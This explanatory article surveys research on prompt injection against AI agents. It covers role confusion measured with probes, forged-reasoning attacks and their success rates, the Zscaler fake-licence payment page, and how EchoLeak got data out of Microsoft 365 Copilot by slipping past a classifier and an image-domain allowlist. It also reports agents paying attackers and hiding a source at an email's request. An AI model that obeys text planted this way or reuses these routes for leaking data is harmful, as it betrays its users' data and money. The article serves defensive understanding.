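# How reading untrusted content can compromise an AI, and which safeguards hold

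## What does it mean for an AI to be compromised by what it reads?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies have built email assistants, coding tools and web browsers on such models, and these products process a great deal of text that neither the developer nor the user wrote, such as incoming mail, web pages, other people's code and messages from other AI systems. This is untrusted content, meaning any text or data that an outsider may have written or altered. The best-known danger is prompt injection, an attack in which a model treats text with low authority as if it had higher authority. For example, an email assistant might follow instructions in a stranger's email, which has no authority over what it does, as if they were the user's own request.

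For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the newest email in their inbox. The email comes from someone posing as a supplier and contains two paragraphs about a delivery date, followed by a request to forward the user's contract folder to an outside address. An assistant that works properly summarises the email, ideally mentioning the request for the folder, but a compromised one sends the folder.

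### How the email reaches the model

The model receives all its input as one stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments. The system prompt comes first, where the developer describes the assistant's job and lists its tools. A tool is a function, such as opening an email, searching files or sending a message, that ordinary software runs when the model requests it. The user's request comes next. The model responds with a request to open the newest email, and the software fetches it and adds its full text to the end of the stream, so the attacker's words are now part of the model's input. The model processes the whole stream again and may write the summary or another tool request, which the software also carries out. A language model that runs in a loop like this is called an agent.

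Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the loop as a formula:

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $a_t$ the action it produces at step $t$, $p$ the user's request, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ the record of all earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ whatever the agent has stored in memory. Once the software has fetched the malicious email, the email is part of $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$, and every later action depends on it as well as on the user's request. This dependence is unavoidable because the model can't summarise an email without processing it.

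Developers try to keep the sources apart with roles. A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text, such as system, user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and special markers show where each one begins and ends. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), these labels should convey that the model may trust and act on its own reasoning, should respond to the user, and should consider tool output but never obey it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) condenses several vendors' documents into one ranking of authority, with the model maker's hard rules first, then the platform's and developer's prompts, then the user's message. Web pages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents come last and have no authority, so the supplier's email has none.

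However, the markers are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and they constrain a model only as far as its training makes them. Ye and Cui's group traces successful attacks to role confusion, in which a model internally treats text as coming from the source it sounds like, regardless of its label.

How much harm a failure can do depends on the AI's tools. A chatbot without tools could at worst write a bad summary of the supplier's email. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that access to files, email or a terminal lets the same textual error affect the outside world.

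### Considering a text and adopting it

An AI considers a text when it uses the text as information about the world, for example, that the sender wants the contract folder. It adopts the text when it lets the text set its goals, trusted facts, judgements or persona, even though the text has no authority to do so.

Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between using a sentence and mentioning it. Someone who shouts "Close the door!" uses the sentence to give an order, while someone who reports that a sign reads "Close the door" only mentions it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the version of this distinction that matters for agents. A document contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user wants a summary, the sentence is part of what the agent should report. If the user has asked the agent to work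 through the steps in the document, the agent should follow it. The words are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from the sentence alone whether to report it or follow it.

An assistant can wrongly adopt four kinds of thing from an email. One is an instruction, as when the assistant forwarded the contract folder. Most research on prompt injection concerns this kind.

Believing a false claim can do as much damage as obeying a planted command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The dangerous part is the claim of approval. In the paper's main experiment, an attacking model wrote emails meant to make an assistant send a reply when its user had authorised only reading. The attacker saw the assistant's system prompt and had three runs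 of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for ordinary, unrefined emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant then treated the forgery as the user's own permission, although it had flagged the cruder version as an injection.

False facts can also outlast the conversation. Siu and He's group gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious document and saves a note to its memory that a certain employee has temporary administrator rights. Days later, it grants that employee access to a database. Even a single false value can be enough, such as a bank account number on an invoice. The agent still pays the invoice, as the user wanted, but the money goes to a different account. Security engineers would say that this attack changes the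 data flow (which values go into the actions) but leaves the control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) intact. An attack that supplies false data but no instructions is called a data injection.

It is harder to tell when an AI's judgement has been compromised, because a good assistant should let evidence change its mind. An assistant can consider a job applicant's praise of their own work and report it, but if it ranks the applicant first because of that praise, it has adopted the applicant's view. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried to test persuasion alone by telling their attacking model to use only arguments, such as that the user would lose a client if nobody replied, and not to invent permissions. The attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a success rate of 79.0% on GPT-5.2. That figure is probably too high for persuasion alone, because the attacker did not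 always follow these rules and some of its successful emails claimed that the user had agreed.

The last kind is a persona, the character and tone in which a model answers. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, mention incidents in which retrieved text made a chatbot hostile although nobody intended an attack. Attackers also do this deliberately. Damianakis and Psounis list six mechanisms by which injected text subverts a model. One changes the situation in which the model answers, either by supplying a fictional world or by assigning the model a character.

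### Where the term comes from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained a command to ignore the task and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 obeyed it, even after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that the problem mattered because companies were building products by pasting their customers' text onto the end of a fixed prompt. Twitter users soon made a recruitment company's bot reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

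In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two such attacks on GPT-3 that November. Goal hijacking replaces the task the developer set, and prompt leaking makes the model disclose the developer's prompt. In both, the attacker is assumed to type into the application. In February 2023, Greshake and Endres's group instead planted text where an application would later retrieve it, on a web page or in an email, so the victim was a user who had asked an ordinary question. They called this indirect prompt injection, of which the supplier's email is an example, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

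Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, someone tries to get a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish the two attacks by what they override. A jailbreak works against the model's safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. The result of an injection can be harmless in itself, as when a shop's support bot recommends a competitor.

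### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a flaw in websites that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless program inserts whatever a visitor types into the username box directly into the text of its query. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a second command, the database takes the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `select * from users where username = ?` and passes the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the question mark's place as a value, so it doesn't run any commands the username contains.

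Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, an interface with one input for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but attacks through the input field still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

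The fix works because SQL has a formal grammar, so the database can set the structure of a query without looking at the values. English has no equivalent. A quoted order still has the form of an order, and readers decide from context whether to act on it. An assistant also has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can store a username without interpreting it, so developers can't simply keep the email away from the part of the system that interprets commands.

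In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against comparing the two attacks. He argues that a language model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, marking the data, and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

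The article suggests another model from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing its higher ones. Here the assistant is the deputy, because it can open the user's contract folder and the supplier cannot. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a fooled model can do. In one such design, a planner that sees only trusted text chooses the actions, and a quarantined reader with no tools reads the email.

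### Should an agent ever follow instructions in a file?

Despite much research, prompt injection has no settled definition. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* found no established definition of the separation between instructions and data that defences were supposed to achieve, and proposed a formal measure of it for models that answer a single prompt. Many defences rest on a simple rule, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*: "Instructions in the data should never be followed." Their system is a small model that deletes injected commands before the text reaches the main model. The rule is easy to test, and it gives the right answer for the supplier's email and for a CV with a hidden demand for an interview.

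The rule against following instructions in data gives the wrong answer when a user asks an agent to work through the to-do list in a file, because every item on the list is such an instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the same objection with other everyday tasks, such as learning to use software from its documentation or following links on a web page. Even DataFilter doesn't apply the rule strictly. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence would ruin a harmless email titled "TODOs for the week" in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, so Wang and Chen's group gives the filter the user's task and trains it to remove only commands that are malicious or extraneous to that task.

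Siu and He's group defines an indirect prompt injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and causes an action that does not serve the user's objective. A cooking agent may therefore take a baking temperature from a recipe on an unknown website, but may not follow an instruction there to email anyone's data. This definition seems right for recipes but helps less with the to-do list. If the user's objective is "do everything on this list", then carrying out an item that an intruder added last night serves it too. The definition also assumes reliable ways to tell which text caused an action and what the user's objective was. The group presents these as a specification of what a defence would need to know, and does not claim that perfect versions exist.

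*Semantic Overlays* (2026) tests a defence that annotates text as data. In every attack that still succeeded, the model had been explicitly told to treat the data as instructions. When a user or developer delegates without limits in this way, the model carries out the document's steps with the developer's full authority. Partial limits were unreliable, because a model told to follow a procedure in the data but never to output a certain string behaved inconsistently. Across six near-identical versions of one test, four gave one result and two gave the other.

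So "never follow instructions in data" is too strict a goal, and a workable one has to depend on what the user has authorized. A user who hands an agent a to-do list gives the list some authority, for certain kinds of action, and the agent goes wrong when it exceeds that authority. Current defences still fall short of this goal. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 injection tests, includes helpful instructions from third parties. Almost all of the ten defences tested on it either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

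Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the problem is not limited to instructions. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply or merely said that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. The false claim made little difference; the main problem was that the model did not keep to what its user had asked for. Two commercial-grade detectors from Meta were not much better than chance at telling the versions apart, but this is weak evidence against them because they saw only the email, which does not reveal whether the claim is true.

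The same gap in evidence is why they argue that some failures are unavoidable. A department head's real approval of the refund and one the sender made up can look identical to the agent. If the agent pays with probability $q$ in both cases, it pays the fraudster with probability $q$ and turns away the honest employee with probability $1-q$. These two error rates add up to one whatever the agent's policy, so better training cannot reduce their sum. Reducing it requires more evidence, such as a signed approval, a look at the records or a question to the user. The proof does not establish how often an agent will face cases it cannot tell apart, since that depends on what it can check.

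## Why do language models mistake text they read for text they should obey?

A model's input contains enough information for it to tell a supplier's email from the user's request. The markers between messages are special tokens that only the software around the model can produce. If an attacker types the same characters into an email, the software turns them into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by finding the last real marker before it and reading the role name that follows the marker. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, needs only two layers to do this, but far larger models still misidentify sources.

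Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to role confusion, in which a model judges the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. The model's output alone can't confirm this, because a model that obeys a web page may have mistaken the page's text for the user's, or may have recognized it as a web page and obeyed it anyway. The group had to look inside the model to tell these cases apart.

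### Measuring the role a model perceives

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect one property from those numbers. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe meant to detect roles, because user messages both carry the user label and sound like user messages. The probe could learn the style and ignore the label.

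Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapping each one in the labels of five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and its final answer. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by what the label did to the hidden states. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, the probe gives each role $r$ a probability:

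$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})}$$

The probe learns the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role, and the five probabilities add up to one. The group calls the probability of the user role "Userness". It calls the probability that a token belongs to the model's own reasoning "CoTness", after chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer.

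They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, the user's messages 3% and the answers 5%. The probes' training data contained no conversations, so these scores were a good sign that the probes measured something real. The group then deleted all the labels, and the reasoning still scored 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user labels, as if a user had typed every word. The reasoning scored 85% as the model's own and 2% as the user's.

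The same thing happened with user messages in four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The group relabelled all the text in 200 real conversations as tool output, the label a command hidden in a web page would carry. The user-style text still scored 76 to 88% as user text and at most 20% as tool output. Under the correct label it had scored 84 to nearly 100% as user text, so relabelling lowered the score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The group concludes that style and labels affect the same internal signal, and that style usually has the larger effect when they conflict.

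### Forged reasoning as a test

If a model treats text as its own reasoning because of how it sounds, an attacker should be able to write reasoning for it. Ye and colleagues tested this by having another language model write a short passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a harmful request was permissible, and appending it to the request. They sent each request only once. On a standard set of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with 0 to 4% of the plain versions. With the forged reasoning added, they complied with about 60% on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. Three models from other developers complied with 74 to 92%.

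Forged reasoning also worked on agents. The group hid a command to upload a file of secrets in 100 web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command alone succeeded on 0 to 2% of pages, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded on 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%.

The forged passages seem to have worked more because of their style than their arguments. When the group replaced the justifications with absurd ones, for instance that the request was fine because the user had a lucky coin, the forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible versions. When a model reworded the original forgeries in a neutral style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The probe readings fell too. On gpt-oss-20b, CoTness averaged 79% for the original forgeries, 29% for the reworded ones and 68% for the model's genuine reasoning.

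Small changes in wording also lowered the success rate. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing the phrase "The user", a common opening in that model's reasoning, cut success from 61% to 42%. Rewriting the fragmentary sentences as normal prose cut it to 26%. Rewriting might also weaken an argument by accident, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, since the quality of the argument hardly affected the result in the lucky coin case.

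### Does confusion predict obedience?

Ordinary injections against agents contain commands but no forged reasoning, so the relevant measure for them is Userness. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in 212 different templates. Some templates stated that the text came from the user or from a tool, others imitated the message formats of various chat models, and some gave no hint of a source. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b and measured Userness only on the words of the command. The success rate was 2% in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% in the highest.

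Templates that claim to come from the user might just be better attacks for some other reason. The group therefore fitted a regression that also accounts for the role each template declared. With $p$ as the probability of success and $U$ as Userness between 0 and 1, the result was:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{declares user}] - 0.64\,[\text{declares tool}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the template makes that declaration and 0 otherwise. Among templates that declare the same role, raising Userness by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so Userness helps predict success beyond what the declared role predicts.

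This is still a correlation from one model and one command. The researchers changed the templates but did not alter the hidden states directly, so a template could raise Userness and separately make the model more compliant. The probes are linear, so they can find only roles that the model encodes as directions in its hidden states. They also require access to a model's internals, so the group could attack GPT-5 but could not measure its role confusion.

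### Perceiving a role or memorising attacks

A model could resist a hidden command to upload a password file in two ways. It could recognise the command as tool output and therefore ignore it, whatever its wording. Or it could match the command to a pattern from its training, where requests to upload password files were usually attacks. Models using either method would score perfectly on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but an unfamiliar attack gets past a model that only memorised patterns. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly memorise. Their results are consistent with this, since models that refused nearly every standard jailbreak failed to resist a new one on the first try.

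Memorising also makes a model less useful for legitimate tasks. If a model learns to distrust text that looks like reasoning but can't tell which reasoning is its own, it will distrust its own too. If it learns to distrust requests to upload files, it will also hesitate when the real user makes one.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained to resist attacks respond to a text's role or to its wording. Earlier tests could not distinguish the two because they always put the attack in the low-authority role. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rank system instructions above user messages, then gave it system prompts that required it to refuse certain requests. They put a sentence cancelling that restriction either in the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or in the system prompt, where the developer is entitled to cancel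 its own rule. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time in the first case and 99.2% in the second, compared with 100% and 74% before the training. The test used only 50 prompts, but the training seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence regardless of where it appeared.

The group then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it had no attacks to memorise. The model still learned a shortcut, treating certain kinds of task as instructions whichever role they came from. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, its answers hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training reduced this problem but exposed a second shortcut, in which the model treated the text closest to the start of the input as its instructions. In one test, putting a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction cut accuracy from 100%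 to below 50%. The researchers got a similar decline by changing only the position numbers that mark where each token is in the input.

Ye and colleagues found signs of the same shortcut inside gpt-oss-20b. Unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

However, the effect of an instruction's position varies between models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of contradictory instructions and varied only how they delivered each one. When both instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was 23 to 63%, and Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later one. The gpt-oss models usually followed the developer's message.

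The researchers first sent models a developer's policy on which tool to call or where to write a file, either as a real system message or as a user message with the words "operator policy" above it. In every setting, every model followed the policy less often when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Of their results, this one casts the most doubt on role labels, because a plain-text label, which anyone can write, had more influence than the role itself.

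### Measuring separation from the outside

Before anyone had role probes, researchers measured the problem through models' answers. The formal measure in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* compares what a model does with the same sentence in two places. Let $s$ be the task, $d$ the data and $x$ an extra sentence that reads like a command. The model $g$ takes instructions and data as separate arguments, and its separation score is

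$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\; D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

where $D$ is the difference between two distributions of answers and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. If the model behaves identically wherever $x$ stands, the score is zero and the model makes no use of the boundary.

Nobody can compute exactly how well a model separates instructions from data, so the researchers built 9,160 test items, each with an extra question whose answer contains a telltale word. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a product review, and the extra question asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" appears in the output only if the model has answered that question. Among the items where the word appears when the question is in the instructions, the score is the share where it disappears when the question is moved into the data. Nine models from around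 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. More capable models did not score higher. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, possibly because stronger models can manage both tasks at once.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. When the prompt specified which block was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, though it still answered hundreds of the embedded questions. Fine-tuning produced similar scores in smaller models but made them less useful. Designs such as *ASIDE* (2025) are meant to improve separation by encoding data tokens differently from instruction tokens.

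*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the developer over the user when their instructions conflict on simple formatting. For instance, the system prompt might demand at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. Six models from 2024 followed such an instruction 75 to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When the instructions conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt on average only 9.6 to 45.8% of the time, and they rarely mentioned the contradiction.

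The study did not explain why this happens. Ye and colleagues took 160 of its conflicts and used gpt-oss-20b's hidden states, before it answered, to predict which instruction the model would follow. Their predictor, the ratio of the system score to the user score, reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Role confusion therefore seems to account for part of these failures, but much remains unexplained.

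### Larger models use more than style

Ye and Cui's group tested its probes only on open models. Edelman and colleagues studied larger commercial models by asking them directly whether a snippet came from a tool. In one test, they placed text from real user messages inside a tool's output, with no markers around it. In the other, they took random web text, which gives no hint of its author, and surrounded it with imitation markers written in ordinary characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never misled by the user text but failed on the imitation markers, while GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to the user text. The theory that models rely on style alone therefore doesn't fully explain how these models behave.

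Attacks that combined both cues worked on every model. In a simple test with harmless tasks, most models, including Claude Opus 5, carried out the attacker's task over 95% of the time. The attacker could insert any characters into the tool's output, though some real tools would filter them.

The group attributes the failure to a gap in the training data. In a normal conversation, the style of a message, the words around it and the real markers all indicate the same role. A model can rely on any of these cues and make almost no mistakes, so training does little to favour the secure one. The group demonstrates this with a two-layer transformer in which a setting $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how much a forged marker counts. At $\eta = 0$ the network always identifies the true role, and at $\eta = 1$ a forged marker causes it to identify the wrong one. But on any conversation without forged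 markers, every value of $\eta$ produces the same hidden states and answers, so training on such conversations cannot push $\eta$ towards zero.

The group also trained a small network in stages that imitate a chat model's training. After ordinary instruction training, the network relied on content, and forged markers had no effect on it. Further training taught it to resist misleading content, but forged markers then began to mislead it.

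A real model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave a similar result. Training it against forged markers did not improve its resistance to misleading content. Training it against misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of forged marker to 36.2%, but did not help with markers in Qwen's own format. These results fit the memorisation account, which predicts that a model learns to resist only the attacks in its training data.

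### Can a model recognise an attack and still obey it?

A competing explanation is that models often detect an attack but comply anyway. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) studied five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in the role of a company's customer service agent. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect from early layers whether the input contained an attack. Yet interventions on the model's internal state before layer 19 rarely changed its decision to comply, so detecting the attack and deciding to comply were separate steps.

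*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had encountered an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it.

These findings weaken the claim that role confusion is the whole cause, but they are compatible with it playing a part. A model can detect that a command is dangerous and still misidentify who wrote it. If it attributes the command to its user, it may comply despite the danger because users have authority.

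Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security vendor Operant AI, also ran a partial replication on two newer open models and again found that role confusion was associated with successful attacks. They compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs and measured how much the model treated the untrusted text as system text, whereas Ye and Cui's group had measured Userness for agent attacks. On Qwen3.6-35B, this score separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for failed attacks. The gap was smaller on Gemma-4-26B, at 0.80 compared with 0.76.

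Another signal did better. It measures how far the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens influence the next one, has moved away from the user's instruction. For successful attacks it reached 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. This result is compatible with role confusion, which could itself cause the shift in attention, since a model that mistakes a command for the user's would presumably attend to it more. Nobody has yet tested this by changing one signal and measuring the other.

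Some of the best evidence that models misperceive the source of text comes from asking them who sent it. Edelman and colleagues had models name the sender of each part of a tool's output, and the only parts they misattributed were injections that had fooled them. Attackers can spoil this test by adding an instruction about how to answer. Gemma 4 31B then named the right source almost every time, although the injections still fooled it. Role probes that the group had trained on conversations made of random tokens still detected the confusion. The model's hidden states represented the text as the user's even when its answer gave the correct source.

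Some attacks don't depend on this confusion. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that make the software around a model move the attacker's text into a role with more authority. The model then reads the role label correctly and obeys the text. A model that identified every role perfectly could still be fooled by an invoice with a false bank account number, because the invoice isn't disguised as a message from the user.

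## How do web pages, emails and documents take over an AI agent?

To control someone else's agent, an attacker has to get text in front of it, and that text has to pass through several stages before it does harm. A fraudulent web page found by the security company Zscaler illustrates these stages. The page, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, poses as documentation for a Python library and tries to make coding agents pay for a worthless licence key.

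### From planting to payment

An attacker first needs somewhere to put the text, which is easy to arrange. This attacker built a website and a GitHub account whose ten repositories link to it and to similar sites. Email is even easier, since anyone can write to a known address.

An agent then has to retrieve the text while working on a task. The attacker filled the page's code with search terms about installing the library and fixing its errors, so the page would rank high in search results. An agent looking for help with one of those errors might open it.

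Next, the software around the model turns the page into text. A browser follows the page's rules about size, colour and position, but many text extractors ignore them. The attacker placed payment instructions for agents far off the left edge of the screen and repeated them in the metadata that describes the page to search engines. A human visitor saw documentation and a request for payment, while an agent also received the hidden instructions. Emails can also hide text in Unicode tag characters, which correspond one-to-one to ordinary letters but aren't displayed by mail programs.

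Hidden instructions never reach the model if the victim's software removes invisible text or gives the model only a picture of the page. Many attackers don't hide their instructions. Plain visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, in web data from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Hidden text also doesn't always contain instructions for an AI. Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used invisible Unicode tag characters to get past email filters.

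Once the text reaches the model, it has to influence the model's next decision. The fake documentation presents a $3 payment as the normal way to clear a "missing licence" error. The user wants the error fixed, so paying looks like part of the task. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the techniques it saw for getting past a model's safeguards as social engineering, such as claims of authority or urgency.

For the attack to work, the agent also needs a tool to act on its decision, in this case one that can pay without asking the user. The page offers a card payment link and code for a small cryptocurrency transfer. A Zscaler research director suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker might have kept the sums low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

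Finally, the attacker benefits if nobody notices. The page produces a fake licence key after receiving a cryptocurrency payment, so an agent that paid could tell its user that it had obtained the licence and solved the problem.

### EchoLeak

An agent that cannot make payments or send email can still leak data through its answers. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported such an attack, EchoLeak, to Microsoft. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files, internal websites and Teams chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email from any outside address could make Copilot leak company data.

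Copilot first had to retrieve the email when an employee asked it a question. Search systems of this kind often represent each piece of text as a point in a mathematical space and retrieve the texts whose points are closest to the question's. A short email is a single point, so few questions would retrieve it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was introduced as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as onboarding or leave, and contained the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

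Microsoft used a classifier meant to stop prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers got past it by addressing their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.

Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot include an image instead. Browsers load images automatically, and the request for this image carried the stolen information to the server in the image's address.

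The last obstacle was that Copilot's web page could load images only from approved domains. The researchers found a Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch any address it received. They pointed the image at this service, which passed the request on to their server. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

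EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, which is all the text the model was given when it answered, including the conversation, the documents it had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. The context doesn't contain everything the employee could open, but it probably includes the material they were asking about. The email also contained an instruction to its reader never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

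The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. They did have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim does so at least occasionally.

Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to act. It published the flaw on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content, and the patches reportedly let organisations restrict its use of outside messages. These changes block the routes the researchers used, but they don't train the model to distinguish instructions by their source.

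Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's article, noted that researchers had already found similar attacks in a dozen products. All of these products combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. However, the fake licence page only needs an agent that can spend money.

### What attackers have tried on the web

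EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, but criminals have since tried indirect injection too. Security companies can examine the criminals' pages and emails, but they rarely learn what happened when an agent read them.

Zscaler tested the licence page on an agent it had built, which could browse the web and make payments with no spending limit. Of the 26 models it tried, four made the payment: two Llama 3 models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but for larger amounts than the page requested, so they probably had another source. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes financial losses to the campaigns Zscaler found, but Zscaler's report does not mention any.

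Zscaler also found a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text told models to treat the site as the official one. None of the 26 models believed this when they could compare it with the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when reading it alone.

In early 2026, Unit 42 described 12 cases of prompt injection on live websites. Several tried to make an agent buy something or send money, and one told it to delete its database. Others were pranks, including a request to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 had little information about which techniques worked, so it rated severity by what the attacker wanted. A "critical" rating doesn't mean that anyone suffered critical harm. One page hid 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI reviewer approve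 a scam advertisement, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed reviewer. Adding up cases from different reports can exaggerate the number of attackers, because some cases overlap. For example, Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a fake running blog that tries to sell shoes to agents.

In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a large archive of public web pages, for known prompt injection patterns. Most of the matches were articles teaching people about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. SecurityWeek reported that the remaining injections included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine manipulation and some malicious attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it saw no significant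 number of advanced attacks. The study is good evidence that sophisticated attacks were rare on ordinary web pages, but it did not cover social media or private email.

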